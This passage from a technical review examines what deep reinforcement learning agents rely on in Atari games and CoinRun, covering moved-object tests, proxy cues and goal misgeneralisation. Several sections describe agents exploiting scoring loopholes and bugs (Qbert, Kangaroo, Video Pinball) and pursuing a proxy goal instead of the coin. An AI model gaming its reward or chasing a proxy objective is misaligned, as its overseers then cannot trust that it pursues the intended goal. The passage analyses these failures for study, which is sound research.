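In Amidar, changing the displayed score made an agent play worse while its saliency map stayed almost the same. The score an agent earns is a more direct measure than a saliency map of whether a new layout matters to it. An experimenter trains the agent on the ordinary game, moves an object, lets the agent play whole games and compares its average scores with and without the change. But a lower score can mean either that the agent misjudged the new scene or that the game became harder, so how to interpret it depends heavily on what the experimenter moved and how far.

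### Tests from 2017 to 2023

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C agents on their own version of Breakout and then raised the paddle slightly. The agents' scores fell sharply, although the only change to the task was that the ball reached the paddle a little sooner. The researchers' own system, which learned rules about how objects affect one another, kept playing well. But it received a list of the objects instead of the screen image, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its success came from the rules and how much from the list.

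Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, placed deep Q-networks trained to play Amidar in unfamiliar states. Some were states that an agent could have reached by acting differently. Others were states that no sequence of actions could produce, such as a board with an enemy removed. The agents made poor decisions even in states that differed only slightly from those they normally visited. An agent that had memorised a route would behave this way when moved off it. An agent with a sound but undertrained strategy might too, since the test changed how familiar the states were as well as where things were.

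In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) shifted the whole screen image and tested other simple changes, such as rotation and altered brightness. The agents lost points, and agents trained to withstand adversarial noise were less robust to these changes than normally trained agents. A whole-screen shift leaves the underlying game unchanged, so a lower score shows that the network depends on where objects appear in the image or on how they line up with its sampling grid. Because all the objects move together, the loss cannot be traced to any one of them.

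*Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) reports that agents trained on basic Atari games could play some variations of them without further training. Their performance depended largely on which changes each variation combined. The study did not isolate the effect of moving objects, but its results are a reason to test alterations one at a time.

### Rewriting the console's memory

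HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games, allows such tests without rebuilding a game. It runs the original game in the emulator and overwrites selected values in the console's memory during play, such as a character's horizontal position. As with Toybox, the game then draws the new scene itself and continues from it.

The drawback is that an experimenter can change only what the memory holds. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) point out in *JAXtari* that the ladder positions in Kangaroo, a platform game, are not in memory. HackAtari therefore cannot move the ladders, though it can remove the monkeys that attack the player. Toybox has no such limit, but it covers only three games.

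Delfosse and colleagues used HackAtari in 2025 to test whether agents could cope with games that had become simpler or had barely changed. Earlier robustness tests had mostly made games harder, and people also do worse when a game gets harder. They trained the agents only on the original games, then ran 30 episodes in each condition with no further training. The change in performance is

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

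where S is the agent's average score, R is the average score of a player that picks actions at random, and the subscripts stand for the modified and original games. The formula measures how far the agent is ahead of random play and asks what share of that lead it has lost. Zero means that the lead is unchanged, −1 (or −100 per cent) means that the agent has dropped to the level of random play, and anything lower means that it does worse than random play.

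Subtracting the random score corrects for alterations that make points easier to score. If an alteration raises a random player's score from 100 to 300 and an agent's from 1,100 to 1,300, the agent's lead is still 1,000 points and PC is zero, although its raw score has risen by 18 per cent. The correction makes PC unstable when an agent is barely ahead of random play. If an agent's score falls from 30 to 28 while the random score stays at 25, its lead shrinks from 5 points to 3, and PC is −40 per cent.

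### Shields moved by one and three pixels

The study's clearest positional test is in Space Invaders, where the shields stop shots from both the player and the invaders. Delfosse and colleagues moved the shields sideways by one pixel and by three. The table gives the average scores of two pixel-input agents and the share of the original score each kept.

| Agent | Original | Shields moved 1 pixel | Shields moved 3 pixels | Kept at 1 pixel | Kept at 3 pixels |
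|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 | 31% | 11% |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 | 90% | 72% |

A random player scores so little in Space Invaders that a round 100 points in both versions is close enough to work the formula. For DQN at three pixels:

PC = [(475 − 100) − (4,173 − 100)] / (4,173 − 100) = −3,698 / 4,073 ≈ −91%

For IMPALA, the same calculation gives −3,262 / 11,414, or about −29 per cent. With the shields moved three pixels, the IMPALA agent still scored about twice as much as the DQN agent did in the unmodified game.

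Chance is unlikely to explain DQN's loss of 2,859 points at one pixel. If episodes are independent and single-game scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two 30-game averages has a standard error of σ√(2/30), or about 0.26σ. DQN's loss would be within two standard errors only if σ were more than about 5,500, well above the agent's average score. The evidence for IMPALA's loss of 1,099 points at one pixel is weaker, because a σ of about 2,100 would put it within two standard errors. For IMPALA's loss at three pixels to be within two standard errors, σ would have to be more than 6,300.

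A shift this small hardly affects how well the shields protect the gun, so a harder game is unlikely to explain a 91 per cent loss. At least two explanations involving position remain. One is that the shields stay in one place throughout training, so even a small shift lines up their pixels with the network's sampling grid in an unfamiliar way.

Moving a shield can also lower the score by blocking the agent's shots. Suppose a shield covers columns 40 to 47 and the agent has learned to stand where its shots travel up column 48. If the shield moves one pixel to the right, it covers column 48 and stops every shot. The agent would then lose points even if its network detected the shield correctly, because it has learned to fire from a particular place rather than to look for a clear line of fire.

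The published scores come from moving the shields in both the game and the image, so they don't separate the effect of the changed picture from that of the firing position. An experimenter could test the two separately. In one condition, the shields would stay in place in the game, but the agent would receive an image with them repainted three pixels away. In the other, the shields would move in the game, but the image would show them in their old place. A lower score in the first condition would point to the picture as the cause, and a lower score in the second would point to the firing position.

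The difference between the two agents is also hard to explain. DQN and IMPALA learn in different ways, and the researchers ran IMPALA in a separate setup. The stronger agent may have encountered a wider range of situations, or its network may be less sensitive to small shifts. The table is good evidence that sensitivity to the shields varies a lot between agents, but poor evidence about why. Results for the study's PPO agents are even harder to interpret, because the paper gives two different descriptions of their network.

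Delfosse and colleagues also had people play the original and altered games, and the people did not show the large drops in performance that the agents did. This helps rule out the possibility that the alterations simply made the games harder. The number of participants is given as 128, 134 and 160 in different places, perhaps because the researchers excluded some people at different stages. The comparison shows that people can manage the altered games, but it doesn't show that an agent trained on one layout should be able to, because people bring a lifetime of experience with objects.

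The paper is still a preprint. Delfosse and colleagues presented it at two workshops in 2025, and their October 2026 follow-up cites only the preprint version.

### Boxing, Fishing Derby and Bowling

Three other alterations in the study concern position, but they are harder to interpret than the shields.

Boxing shows two boxers from above, and the score is the number of points the agent's boxer wins minus the number it concedes. The alteration swaps the boxers' positions, so a player that normally starts on the left has to approach its opponent from the right. Because the swap changes both the boxers' screen positions and the direction from one to the other, a lower score could come from a rule tied to screen position or from one that works in only one direction. The paper lists identical figures for IMPALA in both conditions. Boxing stops at 100 points, so an agent near the maximum could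 produce the same average twice, but a copying error is at least as likely. These figures are therefore weak evidence that IMPALA coped with the swap.

In Fishing Derby, two players fish from opposite sides of a lake while a shark tries to steal the catch. The alteration puts the fish on different sides. In the same group's later reimplementation, half the fish stay in an area on the left and half in an area on the right. Fish that stay close to a player's side may be easier to catch, and fish on the far side may be out of reach, so the alteration changes the game's difficulty as well as its layout. The study gives no random player's score for this game, so PC can't be calculated, and comparing raw scores can't correct for the change in difficulty.

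In Bowling, unlike in Space Invaders, shifting the player barely changed the pixel-input agents' raw scores. Raw scores are a better guide than PC here because the random player's score listed for Bowling looks like an error, which would distort PC.

This could mean that the agents had learned how the player, ball and pins relate to one another, or equally that they ignored the player. An agent that releases the ball after a fixed delay and steers it at a fixed moment would also keep its score, as long as the shift barely changed the ball's path to the pins. The Bowling result at least shows that moving an object does not always ruin a convolutional agent's performance, even though the agent's features change.

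### A wider test with rebuilt games

The same research group has since repeated the general experiment on a larger scale with JAXtari, a set of more than 45 Atari games. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote the games so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. An experimenter can change a game's rules before it starts or move an object after any step, and can alter things that HackAtari could not, including Kangaroo's ladders. The games are close reimplementations, not exact copies. The researchers do not expect an agent trained in one simulator to work in the other, so they trained new agents.

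The agents trained using PPO with the Nature-CNN for 10 million steps, with three training runs for each of 15 games. Each agent was then tested on altered versions of its game for ten episodes per run and scored with the formula from the 2025 study. The combined result is the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the values and averages the rest, so that a few extreme games can't dominate.

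PC was negative for most of the alterations. Because gains and losses can cancel (changes of +50 and −50 per cent average to zero), the researchers also averaged the size of the changes regardless of sign. This average stayed well above zero. Some games became too hard for the agents merely because the objects looked different or the task was simpler.

The result supports the claim that these agents are fragile, but adds little evidence about position. The study does not report moved objects separately from new colours, speeds and rules. Its 15 games do not include Space Invaders, Boxing, Fishing Derby or Bowling, so it repeats none of the four positional tests. The study does include Breakout, but the eight alterations listed for that game change colours, the size of the paddle, or how the ball moves. None raises the paddle or shifts the wall. Amidar has also been rebuilt, but has no ready-made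 alterations yet.

*JAXtari* also warns that some alterations change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes score comparisons ambiguous. It recommends reporting changes to pictures, dynamics and rewards separately. A separate category for moved objects would also help, since alterations like the split shoals in Fishing Derby change both the layout and the difficulty.

The main gain for positional tests is speed. A pixel-input agent trains for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, and testing the agents on all the alterations took about two hours of processor time. The Breakout tunnel experiments used one or two agents each. At this speed, a researcher could train dozens of agents with each algorithm and move the wall or paddle by every distance from one to twenty pixels.

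### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If a network fails because moved pixels produce unfamiliar features, one remedy is to give it the objects directly. Object-centric agents do this in several ways, which preserve different amounts of information about position.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, describes Successive Concept Bottlenecks Agents (SCoBots), which start with a list of each object's coordinates and colour. They then calculate quantities from the list, such as the ball's speed and its horizontal distance from the player, and the policy uses these quantities to choose an action. A person can inspect the quantities and remove those the agent should not rely on.

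The 2025 study lists a score of 99 for SCoBots in ordinary Bowling and 0 with the player shifted. These entries are probably a copying error, because the same figures appear for SCoBots in Boxing, where 99 is almost the maximum. If correct, they would mean that SCoBots failed completely in a test that hardly affected the pixel-input agents. The Boxing entries are more believable, and they also show a complete failure, with the score falling from 99 with the boxers in their usual places to 0 when they swapped.

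A list of distances can fail in this way because distances also have usual values in training. A hypothetical boxing agent might use only d, the opponent's horizontal position minus its own. In training, the opponent is always on the right, and d lies between 20 and 80. The agent learns to move right if d is more than 20 and to punch otherwise. After the swap, d might be −60, which is less than 20, so the agent punches while too far away to hit its opponent. The rule is relational, and it would still work if the whole scene shifted, because d would not change. It fails after the swap because training never included an opponent on the left.

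Raw coordinates cause a further problem when an object never moves during training. Suppose a unit in the network computes wx + b, where x is an object's coordinate, and x is always 0.2 in training. A unit with w = 1 and b = 0 outputs 0.2 on every training example, and so does a unit with w = 10 and b = −1.8. If someone then moves the object to 0.3, the first unit outputs 0.3 and the second outputs 1.2. The network may therefore respond a little or a lot to a small move, depending on its initial weights. The untrained weights in a flattened layer cause the same kind of problem, and replacing pixels with a list of coordinates does not remove it.

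Other designs keep the layout of the screen but simplify the network's input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes agents that mask out every pixel not belonging to an object, then pass the rest to an ordinary convolutional network. A variant called "planes" gives each kind of object its own layer, marking their positions. In Space Invaders, the shields are on one layer and the aliens on another, with no colours or background. In the 2025 tests, the planes agent kept its Space Invaders score when the shields moved.

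The planes agent's input still contains the absolute position of every object, so its steady score can't come from a lack of positional information. More likely, the simpler input makes a small shift matter less. A shield on its own layer is a block of marked cells, and a shift of a pixel or so changes only its edges, whereas the standard image mixes the shields with everything else in shades of grey. If this explanation is right, the pixel-input DQN agent's score collapsed more because of how its network processes the picture than because it had learned to fire from a particular place. A planes agent that stood at a fixed spot beside a shield would have lost its shots too. The comparison suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two agents may also have learned different ways to play.

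*Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger study of the same idea. It treats layers of this kind as a general way to reduce reliance on misleading visual cues. The layers remove colour and texture from the input by design, but an agent that receives them can still learn a fixed location for a shield, a ladder or a goal if the object never appeared anywhere else in training.

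## Exploited game mechanics and what the agents relied on

Some agents earn high scores by exploiting a peculiarity of the game, such as an opponent that always reacts in the same way or a bonus that a player can collect indefinitely. The exploit is usually easy to see, but it is harder to find out what information the agent uses to carry it out. The agent might repeat a memorised series of moves, follow an object that moves with the one that matters, or react to a fixed place on the screen. Altering the game, as in the Space Invaders shield test, can distinguish these possibilities, but for several well-known exploits the only evidence is a saliency map or a video.

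### The winning shot in Pong

Greydanus and colleagues trained an A3C agent that beat Pong's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching the agent play, they first thought it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

In their 2024 paper on SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues explain that a ball that hits the middle of the paddle flies back flat, and the opponent catches it easily. For a steep return, the ball must hit the outer three pixels at either end of the 16-pixel paddle, and the opponent still catches about 22 per cent of those shots. Delfosse and colleagues estimate that a randomly placed paddle hits a winning shot about 3 per cent of the time. An agent that wins most of its points with steep returns must therefore be placing the paddle within a few pixels of the right height.

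The saliency map didn't fit the idea that the agent was luring its opponent. While the agent lined up the shot, its own paddle was bright, and the ball and the opponent were almost dark. After the shot, the saliency moved to the ball, although neither paddle could affect the outcome any more. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent hardly needs to watch them and wins through a precise series of actions. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to one opponent.

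They did not change anything in the game to check this, and at least two other explanations fit the same map. The agent might always move its paddle to one place on the screen because rallies against this opponent tend to end there. Or its recurrent layer might already have computed the landing point from earlier frames. The bright paddle is slight evidence against a fixed series of moves, since an agent that replays moves blindly does not need to know its own position. But the agent could still be using the paddle to tell how far along the series it is, much as the Amidar agent might use the score.

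Three changes to the game, each made just after the opponent's return, would help distinguish between the explanations. The table shows how each explanation predicts the winning shot would turn out after each change.

| The agent relies on | Ball hidden from then on | Ball's path raised by five pixels | Paddle knocked off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed series of moves | Works | Fails | Fails |
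| A fixed place for the paddle | Works | Fails | Works after a correction |
| The ball's path, seen while it approaches | Fails | Works | Works after a correction |

If an agent had predicted the landing point before the opponent's return, the change would have to come earlier. A hidden ball is also unfamiliar to the agent, so a failure in that column alone would be weak evidence.

The claim that the game was deterministic also needs checking. Greydanus and colleagues used the OpenAI Gym library but do not say which version of Pong they ran. Some versions use sticky actions, meaning that the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of taking the new one. With sticky actions, a series of 20 moves, each different from the one before, would run unaltered only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent of the time. A memorised series could therefore explain a win rate above 95 per cent only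 in a version without them.

### The opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball

Other Pong agents depended heavily on the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues found this in 2024 because the last stage of a SCoBot is a decision tree, which a person can read branch by branch. The tree compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and made little use of the ball.

The rule works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle's height therefore follows the ball's with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random player run for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996.

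That is accurate enough to play by. If the ball's height is spread evenly over a court 156 pixels high, its standard deviation is 156/√12 ≈ 45 pixels. The typical error when predicting the ball's height from the opponent's is then

45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

A 16-pixel paddle centred on the predicted height would usually hit the ball. The correlation may be lower against a strong player, whose steep shots move too fast for the opponent to follow. The researchers suggest that the paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

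They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary pixel-input agents trained with PPO fell to the level of random play, and DQN agents did similarly badly. The pixel-input agents' saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible strategy. When the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects and trained them again, the new agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden, so information about the ball was enough to learn the game. The original agents' failure is harder to interpret, because they had never seen a court without an opponent in training.

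A second test keeps the opponent on the screen but freezes its paddle whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, so the paddle's height no longer follows the ball. The paddle moves again when the ball is on its way back, so the opponent can still return shots. In 2025, Delfosse and colleagues ran this test on six pixel-input agents, three of them (C51, i-DQN and M-DQN) variants of DQN. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first to 21 points wins. The last column gives the change in the agent's lead over a random player, which scores −20.6 in both versions.

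| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |

The agents seem to watch the opponent for more than deciding where to aim. Poor aim would have made points harder to win, but it would not directly have made the agent miss the ball, which is the only way to lose a point in Pong. A score of −15 means that the agent won 6 points and missed the ball 21 times, compared with about two misses in an ordinary game that ends with a score of 19.

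The altered game is no harder for people. The human players in the study were poor at Pong, and their average score rose slightly, from −15.2 in the ordinary game to −12.2 in the altered one, with wide uncertainty on both figures. A fixed series of moves doesn't explain the results either, because all the agents played with sticky actions and most of them still scored close to 20 in the ordinary game.

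IMPALA's score barely changed, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap. IMPALA may have learned to follow the ball, but as with the Space Invaders shields, the scores don't show why it coped better than the other agents.

Results varied just as much among agents that receive objects instead of pixels. The score of an agent given a list of object coordinates fell from 19 to −20, even though the list included the ball's position. The planes agent's score only fell from 19 to 17. An agent with exact information about the ball can therefore still learn to follow the opponent, because the reward doesn't favor following the ball as long as the two move together. An added reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball does favor it, and agents trained this way in the 2024 study did not rely on the opponent.

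The proxy here is the position of an object rather than a fixed place on the screen. The SCoBots used a relational feature, the vertical distance between their own paddle and the opponent's, when they should have used the distance to the ball. Shifting the whole scene leaves the distance between the paddles unchanged, so a translation intervention that moves everything together would not detect this reliance. For the pixel-input agents, nobody has shown whether the network computes the distance between the paddles or links each height of the opponent's paddle to a height for its own.

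### Nudging the table in Video Pinball

In Video Pinball, a player normally keeps the ball in play with two flippers at the bottom of the table. The player can also nudge the table, but nudging too hard or too often causes a "tilt", which ends the turn. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a DQN agent that steered the ball only by nudging the table, without ever causing a tilt.

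The agent first nudged the ball through a pipe at the top right of the pinball table four times, which earned an extra ball. It could not earn another extra ball this way until it had lost one, so it then moved the ball to a pipe at the top left and sent it through repeatedly. Each pass there scored the same as a pass on the right, but also raised a bonus that the game awards when the ball is lost. The researchers note that a real pinball machine would probably tilt after a few strong movements, so the trick depends on how leniently the program treats nudging.

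They used layer-wise relevance propagation to map how much each pixel contributed to the agent's decisions. At first, the relevant pixels were on the ball and the right-hand pipe. As the ball passed through the pipe, relevance also appeared on a row of icons at the bottom of the screen, where a new icon marks each pass. After the fourth pass, the middle icon changes to an X and the screen flashes white. Relevance then shifted from the icons to the left-hand pipe. The flippers stayed dark in the relevance maps throughout, consistent with how the agent played.

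The agent is unlikely to be replaying a memorised series of nudges. One in ten of its decisions is random, which means about 90 random actions per minute of play, so small errors would build up quickly unless it reacted to where the ball had gone.

It is less certain that the agent counts its passes by looking at the icons. The relevance maps fit this explanation, but the white flash or the change in the ball's surroundings could also trigger the switch to the left. An experimenter could test this by painting the X on the screen from the start of the game. If the agent uses the icons as a counter, it should go straight to the left-hand pipe and give up the extra ball.

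Lapuschkin and colleagues ran this kind of test on an image classifier in the same paper, but not on the pinball agent. The relevance maps for pictures of horses highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. Cutting the tag out weakened the classifier's "horse" answer, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

The agent may well have relied partly on location, because the pipes and the icons never move. The network could have recognised a pipe by its shape, or it could have learned that bringing the ball to the upper left of the screen scores points. An experimenter would have to move the pipe in the game and see whether the agent steered towards the pipe or its old position to tell which it had learned.

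### A stalled game of Breakout

The same study found a failure in which position clearly played a part. When most of the bricks in Breakout were gone, the DQN agent would not press "fire" to launch a new ball unless its paddle was roughly in the centre.

In the recorded example, the agent moved the paddle to the right to catch a ball, missed it, and kept choosing "right". The paddle was already at the edge, so the picture did not change. A network without memory or randomness gives the same output for the same input, so the game hung at decision 764. The agent's random actions were switched off for this run. When one decision in ten is random and there are four actions to choose from, a random "fire" comes up every 40 decisions on average, or in under three seconds, so the fault does not show in the agent's normal score.

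Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of training on nearly empty boards. The agent had learned to press "fire" earlier in training, but rarely met this situation once it played well. The paddle's position and the missing bricks both seem to matter. Launching balls from many paddle positions with the wall intact would show how much each contributes.

### Two exploits in Qbert

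In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube it lands on, and finishes the level when all of them have changed. Enemies chase the player over the cubes. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents to play this game from pixels, with the usual stack of four 84-by-84 frames as input. They used an evolution strategy instead of gradient updates. This method makes 798 copies of a network, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and lets each copy play one game. The next network is a weighted average of the 50 best copies.

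One agent scored a few points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy brought enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the cycle. This trick exploits the scoring rules and needs no programming error. The timing of the jump suggests that the agent relied on the distance between player and enemy, which is a relational cue. But it repeated the trick in the upper left of the pyramid, so it could equally have learned to jump when an enemy reached a certain cube. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not test which cue the agent used.

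Another agent finished the first level and then hopped between the cubes, seemingly at random. The cubes began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million points, but the game did not move on to the second level. The researchers call this a bug and say they don't know what causes it. In the BBC's "AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game", Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade version, said the behaviour didn't look right, though he was not familiar with the home version's code.

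The exploit did not work reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same network 30 times, starting each run after a random number of idle steps, up to 30. It scored poorly in 22 of the runs. The average score was 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is about what one would expect if the agent triggered the bug and reached 960,000 in eight runs and scored about 10,000 in the rest.

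The agent always took the action with the highest output, so its choices added no randomness. The idle steps must have caused the differences between its runs, unless the game had some other source of chance. They affect where the enemies are when the agent reaches a given cube, but they don't move the cubes. Several other Qbert agents in the study got the same score in all 30 runs despite the idle steps.

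This is fairly good evidence that the exploit depends on timing, but it doesn't show whether the bug itself needs exact timing or the agent stopped making the right moves. An experimenter could record the moves of a successful game and replay them after a different number of idle steps. If the replay triggered the bug from a start where the agent had failed, the bug would not need exact timing, and the agent's choices would explain the failure. Neither result would show that the agent had learned where particular cubes are. Showing that would require moving the pyramid on the screen, which the study did not do.

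### Kangaroo and Fishing Derby

The 2025 tests by Delfosse and colleagues include an exploit easier to interpret. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more in total than climbing to the joey, and agents tend to stay there and punch.

When researchers removed the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo, the path to the joey became safe, but the agents' scores collapsed. DQN fell from 9,669 points to 19, PPO from 13,525 to 0, and IMPALA from 6,244 to 0, while human players improved from 460 to 2,431. The agents had learned to punch monkeys, which earned the most points, and could not climb to the joey when the monkeys were gone. In 2024, SCoBots completed the level when given an added reward for progress towards the joey, so the original reward was a large part of the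 problem. The tests do not show whether the agents punch when they see a monkey or punch from a habitual spot that monkeys tend to reach.

Fishing Derby is the better candidate for a positional habit. When the fish moved to different sides of the lake, DQN fell from 32 to −90 and PPO from 41 to −98. The score is again the difference between the two players. The change may have made the game harder, but IMPALA still scored 27, down from 34, and i-DQN scored 20, down from 32. An agent that plays from pixels can therefore win the altered game, so greater difficulty alone is a poor explanation for losses this large. The DQN and PPO agents probably kept fishing where the fish used to be, but confirming this would require a recording of where they lowered their lines.

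Some game mechanics give an advantage only in a particular place, so an agent has to use location to exploit them. In the game Alien, an agent evolved by Chrabaszcz and colleagues picked up an item that makes the player invincible, then went to the spot where enemies appear and collected points as they arrived. The agent could not tell when the invincibility had run out. A University of Texas at Austin page on evolved players describes a similar case in Beam Rider, where an agent became invincible by staying in a particular place on the screen. That project tried several kinds of input, so this agent may not have played from pixels.

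### Sorting the cases

In the table below, the first three columns after the name describe what the agent relied on. The last column describes the game, so a case can have an entry there regardless of which cue the agent used.

| Case | Fixed sequence | Proxy cue | Positional cue | Flaw or loophole in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: winning shot | Proposed from a saliency map, untested | Untested | Untested | None, but a predictable opponent |
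| Pong: following the opponent | Unlikely, given sticky actions | Yes, in five of six pixel-input agents | Unclear whether height is absolute or relative | None, but a predictable opponent |
| Video Pinball: nudging | Unlikely, given random actions | No evidence | Possible, since pipes and icons never move | Lenient tilt rule |
| Breakout: stalled game | No | No evidence | Yes, the paddle's place on a nearly empty board | None |
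| Qbert: luring enemies off the pyramid | Untested | No evidence | Untested | An enemy's death pays for an extra life |
| Qbert: blinking cubes | Possible, since timing matters | Untested | Untested | Probably a bug, cause unknown |
| Kangaroo: punching monkeys | Unlikely, given sticky actions | No evidence | Untested | Punching pays more than the rescue |
| Fishing Derby: fish on different sides | Unlikely, given sticky actions | No evidence | Probable in DQN and PPO | None |

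## Goal or usual place of the goal: CoinRun and maze agents

Procedurally generated games remove most of the fixed layout that Atari agents can rely on. A program builds each level from a random number, called a seed, and each seed gives a different arrangement of walls, platforms and enemies. A designer can still put the goal in the same place in every level. An agent then earns the same reward in training whether it heads for the goal or for the goal's usual place. Moving the goal after training shows which it learned.

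In CoinRun, a game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the player's character starts at the far left of each level and the only coin lies at the far right, with enemies and other obstacles in between. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character gets the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 time steps.

The camera follows the character, so the coin has no fixed place on the screen. It comes into view on the right and moves towards the centre as the character approaches. But the coin is always at the end of the level, so a shortcut in CoinRun would be to keep moving in one direction, such as right, rather than to respond to particular pixels.

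### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested for this shortcut in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train agents with a memoryless Impala-CNN for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin on the way.

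*CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on the same number of levels and steps, and reports that it got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. Many of these successes could be accidental, because a character running to the right will often touch a coin in its path. A baseline agent, included to show how often this happens, got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels. The paper suggests that the trained agent may owe the remaining 3.63 points to being better at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

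Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have weakly influenced their movements.

They also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The 2023 figures suggest that an agent that always runs right misses about 41 per cent of randomly placed coins. If so, it would miss the coin in only 0.02 × 0.41 ≈ 0.8 per cent of training levels, yet this small loss of reward was enough to make agents more likely to learn to go to the coin.

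In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could collect coins anywhere. This seems to be because the coin was sometimes away from the end wall, so reaching the end no longer guaranteed the reward.

### Wrong target or lost skill

An agent that misses a moved coin may have failed to navigate an unfamiliar scene, or it may have played as well as before but headed for the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call the second case goal misgeneralisation. The agent earns little of the intended reward R but acts capably, as if it were maximising a different reward R′. In CoinRun, R is for touching the coin and R′ might be for moving right. If the character dies or gets stuck, they count that as a capability failure.

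Scores alone don't show whether an agent has lost its ability to play or is playing competently towards another goal. The DQN agent's collapse in Space Invaders, for example, is consistent with both. The two are easy to tell apart in CoinRun, because the character has to clear the same obstacles whether it is heading for the coin or the wall.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test that compares two explanations of a path τ through the game. One is that the path comes from an agent with some goal, and the other is that it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions:

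p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The sums run over possible goals R and devices d, and η is the prior probability of each. If the reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device, the test classifies the case as goal misgeneralisation.

They tried the test on a 20-by-20 grid, using artificial paths to represent each kind of behaviour. In the table, a lower number means the explanation makes the path more probable.

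| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the usual place | 14.1 | 30 |
| Start moved, agent mostly wanders at random | 72 | 69 |
| Goal and start moved, agent reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 |

For the agent that goes to the usual place, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, so the goal explanation makes its path e^15.9, or about eight million, times more probable than the device explanation does. The device explanation fits the wandering agent's path slightly better. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also describes only behaviour. Any square on the grid can be a goal, so an agent that reliably goes to one location counts as goal-directed, whatever its network represents.

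### The coin, the wall and the direction

An agent that has learned to move right and one that has learned to go to the end wall would behave the same way in an ordinary level. To distinguish between the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, so the true rate of exceptions is probably below about 3 per cent.

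The value estimate behaved differently. In a typical run it peaked just before the character passed through the wall, although the agent didn't stop there or come back. The researchers also compared value estimates for 950 images from various stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

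The policy and the value estimate share the same convolutional layers, so the network can evidently use the same picture in two ways. A gradient map of the value estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The permeable wall shows that the agent was not heading for the wall, though someone with only that map might have guessed that it was. The bright tunnel in the Breakout value maps raised the same problem.

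### Object detectors in a CoinRun agent

An agent that ignores a moved coin may still have a feature that detects coins. In 2020, researchers found such a feature in a CoinRun agent with five convolutional layers, which they had trained using PPO for about two billion steps. They calculated how much each activation in the third layer contributed to the value estimate, then used a factorisation method to group the channels into a few directions. Some of these directions matched coins, buzzsaws, and enemies moving left.

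The researchers checked two of these detectors by removing them. If v is the direction for buzzsaws and a is the list of channel values at one place in the grid, the edit changes a to

a′ = a − (a · v / ‖v‖²) v

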